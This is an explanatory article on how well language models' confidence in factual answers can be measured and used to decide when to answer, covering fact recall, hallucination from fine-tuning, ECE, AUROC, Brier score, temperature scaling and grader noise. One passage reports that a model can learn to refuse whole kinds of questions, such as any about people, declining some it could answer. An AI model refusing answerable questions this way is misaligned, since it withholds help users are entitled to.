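# Calibration of confidence in neural question-answering models: can a model's confidence in each fact be read out and used to decide when to answer?

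## Facts in the weights and the idea that each carries a confidence

In question answering, calibration is how closely a system's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. If a well-calibrated system gives a hundred answers a confidence of 0.8 each, about eighty of them are correct. Calibration matters for language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because they answer many factual questions from what they learned in training, without looking anything up, and produce a wrong birthplace as fluently as a right one. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations. A reliable confidence score for each answer would let a user discard the doubtful ones, or let the model reply "I don't know" when its confidence is low. Whether researchers can get such a score depends partly on how a model stores facts.

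### How a language model produces an answer

Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes how a language model works on tokens, which are chunks of words. It predicts the next token from the ones before it and repeats this step until the answer is complete. After "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in an older model such as GPT-2. A separate rule then picks one, either by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most probable one.

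The probabilities come out of a calculation in layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total for a given token at a given layer is its hidden state. Most layers have two parts: attention, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score z for each vocabulary entry, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

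p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

The model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1 across the whole vocabulary, whatever the question is. A model asked about a person who never existed therefore still produces a full distribution, and some token still has the highest probability.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to compute hidden states and probabilities. They stay fixed while the model answers, but the model computes new hidden states and probabilities for each text.

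Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed many facts but is poor at conversation. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are natural continuations. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, in which it trains on questions paired with written answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and a person or program scores them.

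In closed-book question answering, a model answers factual questions from its weights alone, without documents or search. The usual test items are short and consist of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "Where is Paris located?" and "France". Experimenters give a base model a few worked examples before the question to establish the format.

### Recalling a fact

Researchers partly understand how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and a somewhat larger model, GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next token should be "Apple". They disabled parts of the computation and measured how the prediction changed.

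In the early layers, the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name accumulates information about the subject. When Geva and colleagues converted that hidden state for "Iron Man" into vocabulary tokens, the top entries included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Most of this information comes from the early MLPs. Switching them off in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Information about the relation then passes to the last token of the prompt, and attention later carries the subject's information there too. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that matches the relation. This step does more than copy the top-ranked token from the subject's hidden state, because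 the right answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average just before extraction.

Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, and saw the extraction step in roughly 70% of them. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) traced the same broad sequence in the newer models LLaMA-3 and Mistral. In Qwen-based models, however, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at the subject's last token, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025).

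The fact that Apple owns Beats Music is spread across the network. Many early MLPs, which are also used for every other subject, help produce the answer, as do the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to its attribute. These links were spread over 150 heads, and a single head could encode hundreds of them.

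### Schulman's knowledge graph

The best-known argument connecting stored facts to confident errors comes from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman treats the trained network as a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph and outputs token predictions. For example, the fine-tuning data might contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains that fact, the model learns only to output what the graph contains. The data might also contain a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If that film is missing from the graph, the model learns to produce a plausible title anyway. Correct training answers can therefore teach a model to make things up. Training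 can also teach a model to withhold facts it has stored.

Goldberg, who retells the argument at more length, says the problem arises because the people writing the answers don't know which facts the model already has, so they can't leave out the harmful ones. Leo Gao had used probability to reach a similar conclusion in 2021, in the post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Let h stand for something the human demonstrator knows and the model does not. A model that imitates the demonstrator's text x has to average over the possible values of h, P(x) = Σ P(x|h)P(h). Drawing one text from that average is the same as guessing a value of h and then writing as if the guess were an observation, so the result sounds as sure as the human did. On this account, the uncertainty still shows in the spread of answers over many draws, though not in any single answer.

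Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections worth keeping. If fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, one wrote, then it simply adds "Solo" to the graph, and nothing false is learned. Another cited OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, in which models after supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than base models did, and less than models with further reinforcement learning. (A third replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only at the largest model size.)

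Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned a base model, PaLM 2-S, on closed-book questions and varied the share whose answers it did not already know. The model fitted the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and stopping early, when it had fitted few of them, largely avoided the loss of accuracy. With longer training, accuracy on new questions varied nearly linearly with how many known and unknown examples the model had fitted. From a baseline of 36.9%, fitting known examples added up to 7.3 points and fitting unknown ones subtracted up to 8.3. By the end of training the model answered every training question correctly, including those like "Solo", but its accuracy on other questions had still fallen, which answers the first objection, at least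 for this model.

It is less clear that the model had learned to guess. After long training on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on questions it had previously answered with complete reliability was 55.8%, against 98.4% after equally long training on well-known facts. Schulman's explanation concerns facts missing from the graph, but the model already had these facts. Damage to old memories would explain the drop at least as well. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that when small models trained on invented biographies were fine-tuned on new people, the associations stored for old ones were quickly corrupted. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related effect from earlier work, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. The evidence closest to Schulman's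 mechanism is the finding by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, that a model's hallucinated answers tend to resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The model may well have both learned to guess and lost old memories.

### A disposition, and no stored number

According to The Decoder, Schulman holds that language models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions, and so could in principle express their uncertainty. This is a weaker claim than saying that every fact in the graph carries its own confidence, as a database entry might carry a reliability score. It concerns what a model can do when asked a question, which does not require a number attached to each fact.

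The recall studies don't support the idea of such a number. If a fact has no single location, there is no obvious place for its score. The graph is also only a loose picture. A link in a real graph can be followed from either end, but *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models can fail on simple reversals of the relations they trained on. What training stores is better described as a tendency to produce a particular answer when given a particular wording. This is similar to a rope's breaking strength, which is a real property of the rope but isn't stored in any part of it, and whose measured value depends on how the rope is pulled.

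Gekhman and colleagues found that whether a model answers a factual question correctly often depends on the prompt and the decoding method. For each question, they built ten prompts, each with four different worked examples, and took one greedy answer and sixteen sampled answers per prompt. They used the fraction of correct answers to measure how well the model knew the fact. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model gave Punta Gorda (correct) as its top answer under some prompts and Belmopan under others. When asked what work Scott McGrew does, it never gave "journalist" as its top answer, but the word appeared among the samples. Across the dataset, the model gave the correct answer every time under greedy decoding for 24% of the facts and never gave it for 36%. For the remaining 40%, it gave the correct answer on some tries but not others, although its weights were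 unchanged.

Computing this fraction requires the correct answer, so it is not yet a confidence, which must be obtained without the answer key. A confidence is a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the model's answer is correct. Someone produces it by asking the model a question and applying a readout, a procedure that turns the model's outputs or internal activity into such a number. The readout may use the token probabilities, ask the model to state how sure it is, or apply a small trained classifier, called a probe, to the hidden states. Two readouts can disagree about the same fact, and there is no stored value to show which is right, so one can only check them against the model's record of right and wrong answers.

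### Four premises

The hope of using a model's confidence in individual facts to decide when to answer rests on four separate claims:

1. Training leaves a graded trace of each fact.
2. Someone can read that trace out.
3. The reading tracks whether the answer is correct, and not only whether the subject is familiar.
4. An outside rule, or the model itself, can act on the reading.

Gekhman and colleagues' middle 40% is evidence that facts leave graded traces, since a model can favour an answer over other plausible ones without producing it under every prompt. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how such traces form in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pre-training of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented things such as a government of Mars. Each exposure raised the log-probability of the right words almost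 at once. The gain then faded roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Repeated exposures add up if they come often enough, but Chang and colleagues suggest that if the gaps between exposures to a fact exceed some threshold, the fact never becomes recallable, however long training lasts.

The size of the trace a fact leaves in the weights depends heavily on repetition. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 in OLMo between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall. Other factors also matter, since *LMEnt* (2025) records models forgetting some facts that occurred more than a thousand times and learning others that occurred ten times or fewer. A trace can also start later than the first exposure. Zucchet and colleagues trained from scratch and found a long plateau in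 which the model had learned which birthplaces and employers were common but almost nothing about any particular person. Chang and colleagues saw no such delay, probably because they started from models already trained on at least 170 billion tokens.

Reading out the trace would be impossible if every readout ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. (This kind of ranking is different from calibration.) A less obvious failure would be a readout that beats chance but predicts errors no better than the obscurity of the person in the question. Anyone can predict from obscurity, without examining the model, that it will do badly on such questions, so the readout would show nothing about how well the model knows the particular fact.

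The claim that a model's internal activity shows whether its answer is correct is the most open to refutation. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", because Obama's name often occurs alongside Chicago in training text. The same association yields correct answers to other questions about him. They argue that the model's internal activity looks largely alike in both cases. If so, a readout of that activity can detect that the model is recalling an association but not that the answer is wrong. A good test of the readout therefore compares right and wrong answers about equally well-known subjects. If a test mixes presidents with obscure footballers, a readout that detects only fame can score well, because models are more accurate about famous people. Models can also be overconfident about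 people they have never encountered. Those studied by Zucchet and colleagues made overconfident predictions about people absent from their training data as soon as they had learned facts about the people in it.

Confidence can be used to decide when to answer in two ways. In the first, an outside rule discards every answer with a confidence below some cut-off, such as 0.7. The rule fails if the answers it keeps are no more accurate than those it discards, or if a cut-off chosen on one set of questions isn't useful on the next. In the second, the model's own tendency to decline depends on its confidence. This could fail even where an outside rule works well. Goldberg notes that a model can learn to refuse by kind of question, for instance by never answering questions about people. Such a model would decline some questions it could answer correctly and still guess at others. The claim that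 a model uses its own confidence to abstain would be wrong if its refusals were unrelated to measured confidence, or if altering the internal signal behind that confidence didn't change them.

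## Calibration and discrimination

A useful readout is well calibrated and also discriminates, meaning it gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It can have either property without the other. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 600 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives each correct answer 0.99 and each wrong one 0.90.

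Model A gives all 1,000 of its answers a confidence of 0.6, and 60% of them are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for deciding when to answer, because any cut-off either keeps every answer or discards every answer. Model B is badly overconfident, since none of its 400 answers with confidence 0.90 is correct. Yet a cut-off of 0.95 removes all of its errors and keeps all of its correct answers.

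### Measuring the two properties

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every p from 0 to 1,

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can check this at every p with a finite test, because too few answers share exactly the same confidence. The usual remedy is to sort the N answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. This gives the expected calibration error, or ECE:

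ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, acc(m) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(m) is their average confidence. Take ten bins of equal width, each including its upper edge. Model A fills a single bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Model B's wrong answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 and its correct ones in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, so

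ECE = 0.6 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.90| = 0.006 + 0.360 = 0.366

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers that a cut-off keeps against the share of wrong answers that it keeps, as the cut-off falls from 1 to 0. The same area is also the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, write it as a count over pairs in which a tie scores one half:

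AUROC = (1 / (n₁ n₀)) · Σ_i Σ_j [ 1(c_i > c_j) + ½ · 1(c_i = c_j) ]

The index i runs over the n₁ correct answers and j over the n₀ wrong ones, c is confidence, and 1(…) equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Each model has 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs. For Model A, both answers in every pair have the same confidence, which gives 0.5. For Model B, the correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair, which gives 1.

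This formula uses only the order of the confidences. Halving all of Model B's confidences would leave its AUROC at 1, which is why Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call the measure "indifferent to calibration". A readout with perfect calibration and an AUROC of 1 must give 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. If AUROC is 1, right and wrong answers never share a confidence value, so the accuracy at each value is either 1 or 0, and calibration requires the confidence to equal that accuracy.

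In real models, calibration and discrimination often improve together. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 had both the highest AUROC (0.88) and the lowest ECE (0.08), while Qwen3-30B was worst on both (0.74 and 0.17). However, when Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true, adding more worked examples to the prompt improved calibration much more than AUROC.

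### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between an answer's confidence and its outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

A lower score is better. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that the score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by giving its true probability of being correct. ECE does not usefully reward this, because a model can reach an ECE of 0 by always giving its average accuracy, as Model A does.

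Grouping the answers by their exact confidence splits the score into two parts:

Brier = Σ_k (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² + Σ_k (n_k / N) a_k(1 − a_k)

In this formula, a_k is the accuracy of the n_k answers with confidence c_k. The left-hand sum measures calibration. The right-hand sum, called refinement, measures how much each group mixes right and wrong answers, and is 0 if no group contains both.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Calibration part | Refinement part |
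|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Model B | 0.366 | 1 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0 |

Model A has the better Brier score, even though its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. That ranking is reasonable if users take each confidence at face value, but misleading if someone will first choose a cut-off using labelled questions. Model B is also much easier to fix. Anyone who has seen a sample of its graded answers can replace 0.99 with 1 and 0.90 with 0, which reduces its Brier score to 0. Rescaling cannot help Model A, because its right and wrong answers would still have the same confidence.

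### How the bins change ECE

Model B's ECE of 0.366 depends on using ten bins. With five bins, its confidences of 0.90 and 0.99 both fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1.0. That bin has an average confidence of 0.954 and an accuracy of 0.6, so ECE drops to 0.354 although the answers and confidences are the same.

The drop occurs because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, sometimes completely. Suppose 500 answers have confidence 0.72 and are 80% correct, while another 500 have confidence 0.78 and are 70% correct. With ten bins, all 1,000 answers fall in the same bin, where confidence and accuracy both average 0.75, so ECE is 0. ECE rises to 0.08 with twenty bins because the two groups fall in separate bins. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports this kind of underestimate in some experiments even with 15 bins.

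Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem by inflating the ECE. If each of Model A's answers had its own bin, every bin would have an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model would be 0.48. Even with ten random groups of 100 answers, chance differences between the groups would produce an ECE of roughly 0.04. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), a study of image classifiers, found that the least biased number of bins changes with the number of test items. It also found that bins holding equal numbers of items were generally less biased than bins of equal width.

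The choice of bins affects ECE more when language models state their confidence, because they use so few values. Dai and Wang found that the three most common numbers made up at least 78% of each model's replies. The same GPT-5.2 answers and stated confidences on one set of multiple-choice questions gave an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, whereas Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, use fifteen of equal width. A gap of 0.03 between two published ECEs may therefore be due entirely to binning.

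### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling. It divides the model's scores for the answer options, also called logits, by a constant T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling is the same operation as the temperature setting used in sampling, but here it changes only the reported confidence. A temperature T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. The highest-scoring option is the same at any T, so accuracy doesn't change.

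Suppose a model answering two-option questions is 80% correct when its confidence is 0.95. Confidence 0.95 corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 between the options, and confidence 0.80 to a difference of 1.39, so dividing the score difference by T = 2.12 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.80. The same T lowers an original confidence of 0.80 to 0.66. If the answers originally given at 0.80 were about 66% correct, this one constant corrects both confidence levels.

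Researchers find T using held-out questions with known answers, usually by choosing the T that gives the correct options the highest total log-probability. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that there is a single best T as long as the model gets at least one held-out question wrong. If it gets them all right, the best T shrinks towards zero and every confidence goes to 1, which makes the model overconfident if its perfect score only reflects a small held-out set. The paper also shows that log-probabilities work as well as the original scores. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, relied on this to apply the method to a fixed list of candidate answers, using each candidate's log-probability as its score. Confidence is harder to define for open questions, which have no such list.

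Using temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier with 100 categories from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out data and raised ECE to 25.5%. No temperature could fully repair Model B, whose wrong answers need a confidence of 0, because the confidence in the top one of K options can never fall below 1/K.

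#### What happens to the ranking

Temperature scaling always preserves the order of the options within a question. AUROC depends on a different order, that of the chosen answers across questions. With two options this order is safe too. If d is the difference between the two scores, the confidence in the chosen answer is

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

A larger d means a higher c at every T, so no two questions can swap places and AUROC stays exactly the same. With three or more options, the confidence depends on how far each rival lies below the top:

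c = 1 / (1 + Σ_k exp(−d_k / T))

Changing the temperature can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four options, in which one item has probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and another has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. At T = 0.3, the first item's confidence rises from 0.45 to 0.59, but the second's rises from 0.40 to 0.77, because lowering the temperature reduces the probabilities of three weak alternatives much more than that of one close alternative. Raising the temperature can also reorder items. At T = 3, the item that began at 0.40 falls just behind a third item that began at 0.38. Two questions are certain to keep their order if one has the larger gap between its top option and each alternative, comparing the closest alternatives first, then the next closest, and so on. Otherwise,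 they may or may not swap.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes AUROC as invariant to temperature scaling in an experiment with four-option questions. In general, temperature scaling can change AUROC, but the practical difference is usually small. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) found that temperature scaling consistently improved ECE in tests on image classifiers but barely changed the usefulness of the confidence ranking.

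Some other recalibration methods worsen the ranking. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out questions. With five bins, it gives every answer from Model B a confidence of 0.6, so Model B becomes perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, like Model A. Amit and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in language models. Binned recalibration gave the lowest ECE of the methods they compared but worsened AUROC.

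### Calibration within subgroups

A single answer is right or wrong, so it cannot show whether a confidence of 0.8 was well calibrated. Calibration is measured over a set of answers, and the same model can be well calibrated on one set and poorly calibrated on another. Suppose Model C also answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and uses only two confidence levels. Half of the questions concern common facts and half concern rare ones.

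| | Confidence 0.8: answers | Correct | Confidence 0.4: answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 400 | 350 (87.5%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Rare facts | 100 | 50 (50%) | 400 | 140 (35%) |
| All | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |

Overall, Model C is perfectly calibrated. On common facts, however, its average confidence is 0.72 and its accuracy 0.82, while on rare facts the figures are 0.48 and 0.38. ECE is 0.10 in each half and 0 in the whole. A user who asks mainly about obscure people would find that half of the answers given with confidence 0.8 are wrong. Fitting a temperature on the mixed questions wouldn't help, since the mixture already looks perfect. (These numbers are invented; measurements of rare and common facts come later.)

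Pooling also inflates measured discrimination. Model C's AUROC is 0.71 over all the questions, but only 0.65 among common facts and 0.55 among rare ones. A readout that detects only whether a fact is common, giving 0.82 to every common fact and 0.38 to every rare one, would be perfectly calibrated overall and within each half. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.73, higher than Model C's, although its AUROC within each half would be 0.5, the level of chance. Amit and colleagues make a related distinction for long outputs, where pooled AUROC can be high because parts of easy responses receive higher confidence than parts of hard ones, even if confidence cannot locate the errors within any single response.

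Rabanser and Papernot discuss a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibration in many subgroups at once. They connect it to a practical test, which is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, that confidence leaves out some information about errors. For Model C, knowing whether a fact is common is enough to improve on the model's confidence. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its cell in the table lowers the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.184.

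Moving to a new kind of question can worsen calibration while leaving some discrimination intact. Kadavath and colleagues trained models on trivia to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. On arithmetic, programming and story-completion tasks, the predictions still helped separate the questions the models could answer from those they couldn't, but they were poorly calibrated.

### Grading errors and ambiguous questions

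All these measures need a person or program to mark each answer right or wrong, and marking mistakes look like errors in the model's confidence. If a grader flips each mark at random with probability p, a group of answers with true accuracy a appears to have accuracy a(1 − 2p) + p. With p = 0.1, perfectly calibrated answers at confidence 0.95 appear to be 86% correct, and those at 0.10 appear to be 18% correct, so the model looks overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when it is low.

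Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a matching formula for AUROC, assuming equal numbers of right and wrong answers:

AUROC with noise = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

A true AUROC of 0.90 would thus appear as 0.82 if the grader marked one answer in ten wrongly. Model B's AUROC, based on 600 right and 400 wrong answers, would drop from 1 to about 0.89, and its Brier score would rise from 0.324 to 0.351. Random grading errors affect competing readouts similarly when the test is large, but systematic errors may favour a particular readout. For example, if a grader tends to reject long answers, a readout that gives long answers low confidence will seem to predict errors better than it does.

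Automatic graders for short answers have made mistakes of this sort. Some count the runs of words that an answer shares with a reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that standard implementations of two such scores return zero when either text is too short: under two words for ROUGE-2 and under four for BLEU. Most of the reference answers in their tests had only one or two words. Another common approach is to ask a second language model whether the answer matches the reference. Its judgments vary with the model, the prompt and the random draw, which can give an AUROC estimate a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Averaging the results from four varied judges roughly halves this.

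The choice of grader can also affect which readout appears best. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested a simple readout, the lowest token probability in the answer. It ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of comparisons when they averaged over several graders, and in 50% when they deliberately picked the most favourable grader each time. Differences of a few hundredths in AUROC between readouts therefore mean little unless they persist when the grader changes.

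Ambiguous questions make calibration hard to measure, even with a careful grader. "France" and "Europe" are both adequate answers to "Where is Paris located?", and a model might give each a probability of 0.5. If the grader accepts both, the model is always right, so it looks underconfident. If the grader accepts only "France" and the model picks between the two at random, it looks perfectly calibrated, even though neither answer is false. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) gives an automatic grader several acceptable answers to such questions and reports results for ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately.

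When the reference answer was picked arbitrarily from several adequate ones, no readout can predict whether the model's answer will be marked correct. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions each have two equally good answers, and a readout predicts the marks on the remaining 800 perfectly. Its AUROC still could not exceed about 0.98, and its Brier score could not fall below 0.05.

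## Confidence in the probabilities of answers

The cheapest readout uses numbers that a model has already computed, the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer s to a question x:

P(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | x, s₁) · … · p(s_N | x, s₁, …, s_{N−1})

This product is the chance that the model, sampling at temperature 1, writes exactly those words. It can differ from the chance that the answer is correct. One reason, unrelated to what the model knows, is that most answers can be worded in several ways, and each wording gets only part of the probability.

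### One answer in several wordings

Suppose a model can answer "Who was the first president of the United States?" in the following ways. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity they leave out the token that ends the answer.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 0.50, 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Washington | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| John Adams | 0.04, 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

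The model gives Washington a total probability of 0.95, but splits it between two wordings, each below 0.5. On another question, where the answer is a year with only one natural wording, the model might give an uncertain guess a probability of 0.6. The product then ranks that guess above Washington, even though the model is nearly certain of Washington. Rescaling the products cannot fix this, because it leaves their order unchanged.

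Length causes a similar problem. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so a full sentence scores lower than a single word even if the model is equally sure of both. Length normalisation, the usual correction, averages the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean in the last column. Kadavath and colleagues used such an average on trivia questions and found that correct answers tended to score better than wrong ones. They avoided the plain sum because harder tasks, such as programming, often need longer answers, so the sum would partly measure length.

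The averaged numbers are no longer probabilities, since those for the two wordings of the correct answer in the table add up to 1.16, which is more than 1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use length normalisation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has "little theoretical justification", despite some practical success.

A more principled fix is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer. Jiang and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice questions, translating each option into German and back to paraphrase it. In one of their examples, the correct option "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. Summing over paraphrases lowered ECE from 0.144 to 0.122 on their hardest test set and from 0.057 to 0.051 on an easier group. The gains were modest, and the method requires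 a list of candidate answers to paraphrase.

### The multiple-choice experiments

The 2020 paper by Jiang and colleagues was also an early warning about token probabilities in general. They tested T5, a Google model, in a version with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), along with UnifiedQA, the same model fine-tuned to answer questions. For each option they divided its probability by the total for all options. Most of the resulting confidences were close to 0 or 1, and many of the confident ones were wrong. Asked what process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a confidence of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00. On the hardest set, UnifiedQA was right 43.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.222. (They binned every option, including those the model did not choose, so this ECE is not comparable with most others.)

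Temperature scaling helped, though the best temperature depended on the questions. In the combination of methods that worked best, the temperature fitted on one group of datasets was 1.35, but 1.13 would have suited the test datasets. The higher temperature left the model somewhat underconfident on the test datasets.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on multiple-choice questions. They studied four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt labelled the options with letters, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it assigned to that option's letter. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, including MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and even TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained five worked examples.

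Using letters probably explains part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues also showed their models lettered options, but they scored the text of each option, so its wording and length could still affect the score. A letter avoids these problems because it is a single token with no synonyms. When Kadavath and colleagues made their models write out the chosen option, calibration was worse. Still, their models were larger than T5 and trained differently, so the format cannot explain all of the difference.

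Good calibration over a list of options is also an easier achievement than it looks. The probabilities of the options need only reflect how each compares with the others on the list. To test whether the models could judge the options on their own merits, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not cure it. An open question is more like this harder case, since nobody guarantees that any of the answers the model is considering is correct. (The models coped better when asked whether one proposed answer was true, which is the starting point for asking a model about its own answers.)

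The experiment covered post-trained models only briefly. Models trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly overconfident, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86.

These tests have become too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) reports that leading models now score above 90% on MMLU. It also had three newer models write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a random sample of the claims. Wikipedia and other web sources supported 68.4% of them and neither confirmed nor refuted another 30.5%. How well a model is calibrated on exam questions is weak evidence of how far to trust it on claims this obscure.

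### Asking the same question again

A second readout works without the model's token probabilities. It samples M replies to the same question, groups those that give the same answer, and takes the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. If 95 of 100 replies name Washington in some form, the confidence is 0.95. With good grouping, this share estimates the total probability of all wordings of the answer, while the product of token probabilities covers only one wording.

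The estimate is noisy when the number of samples, M, is small. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature. A model that gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1 gives them 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5, and under greedy decoding it always produces the first. Agreement at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence that the model is confident or correct.

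In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a large scale. They introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers looked for facts with a single answer that would not change over time. They kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong and a second person independently found the same answer as the writer. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

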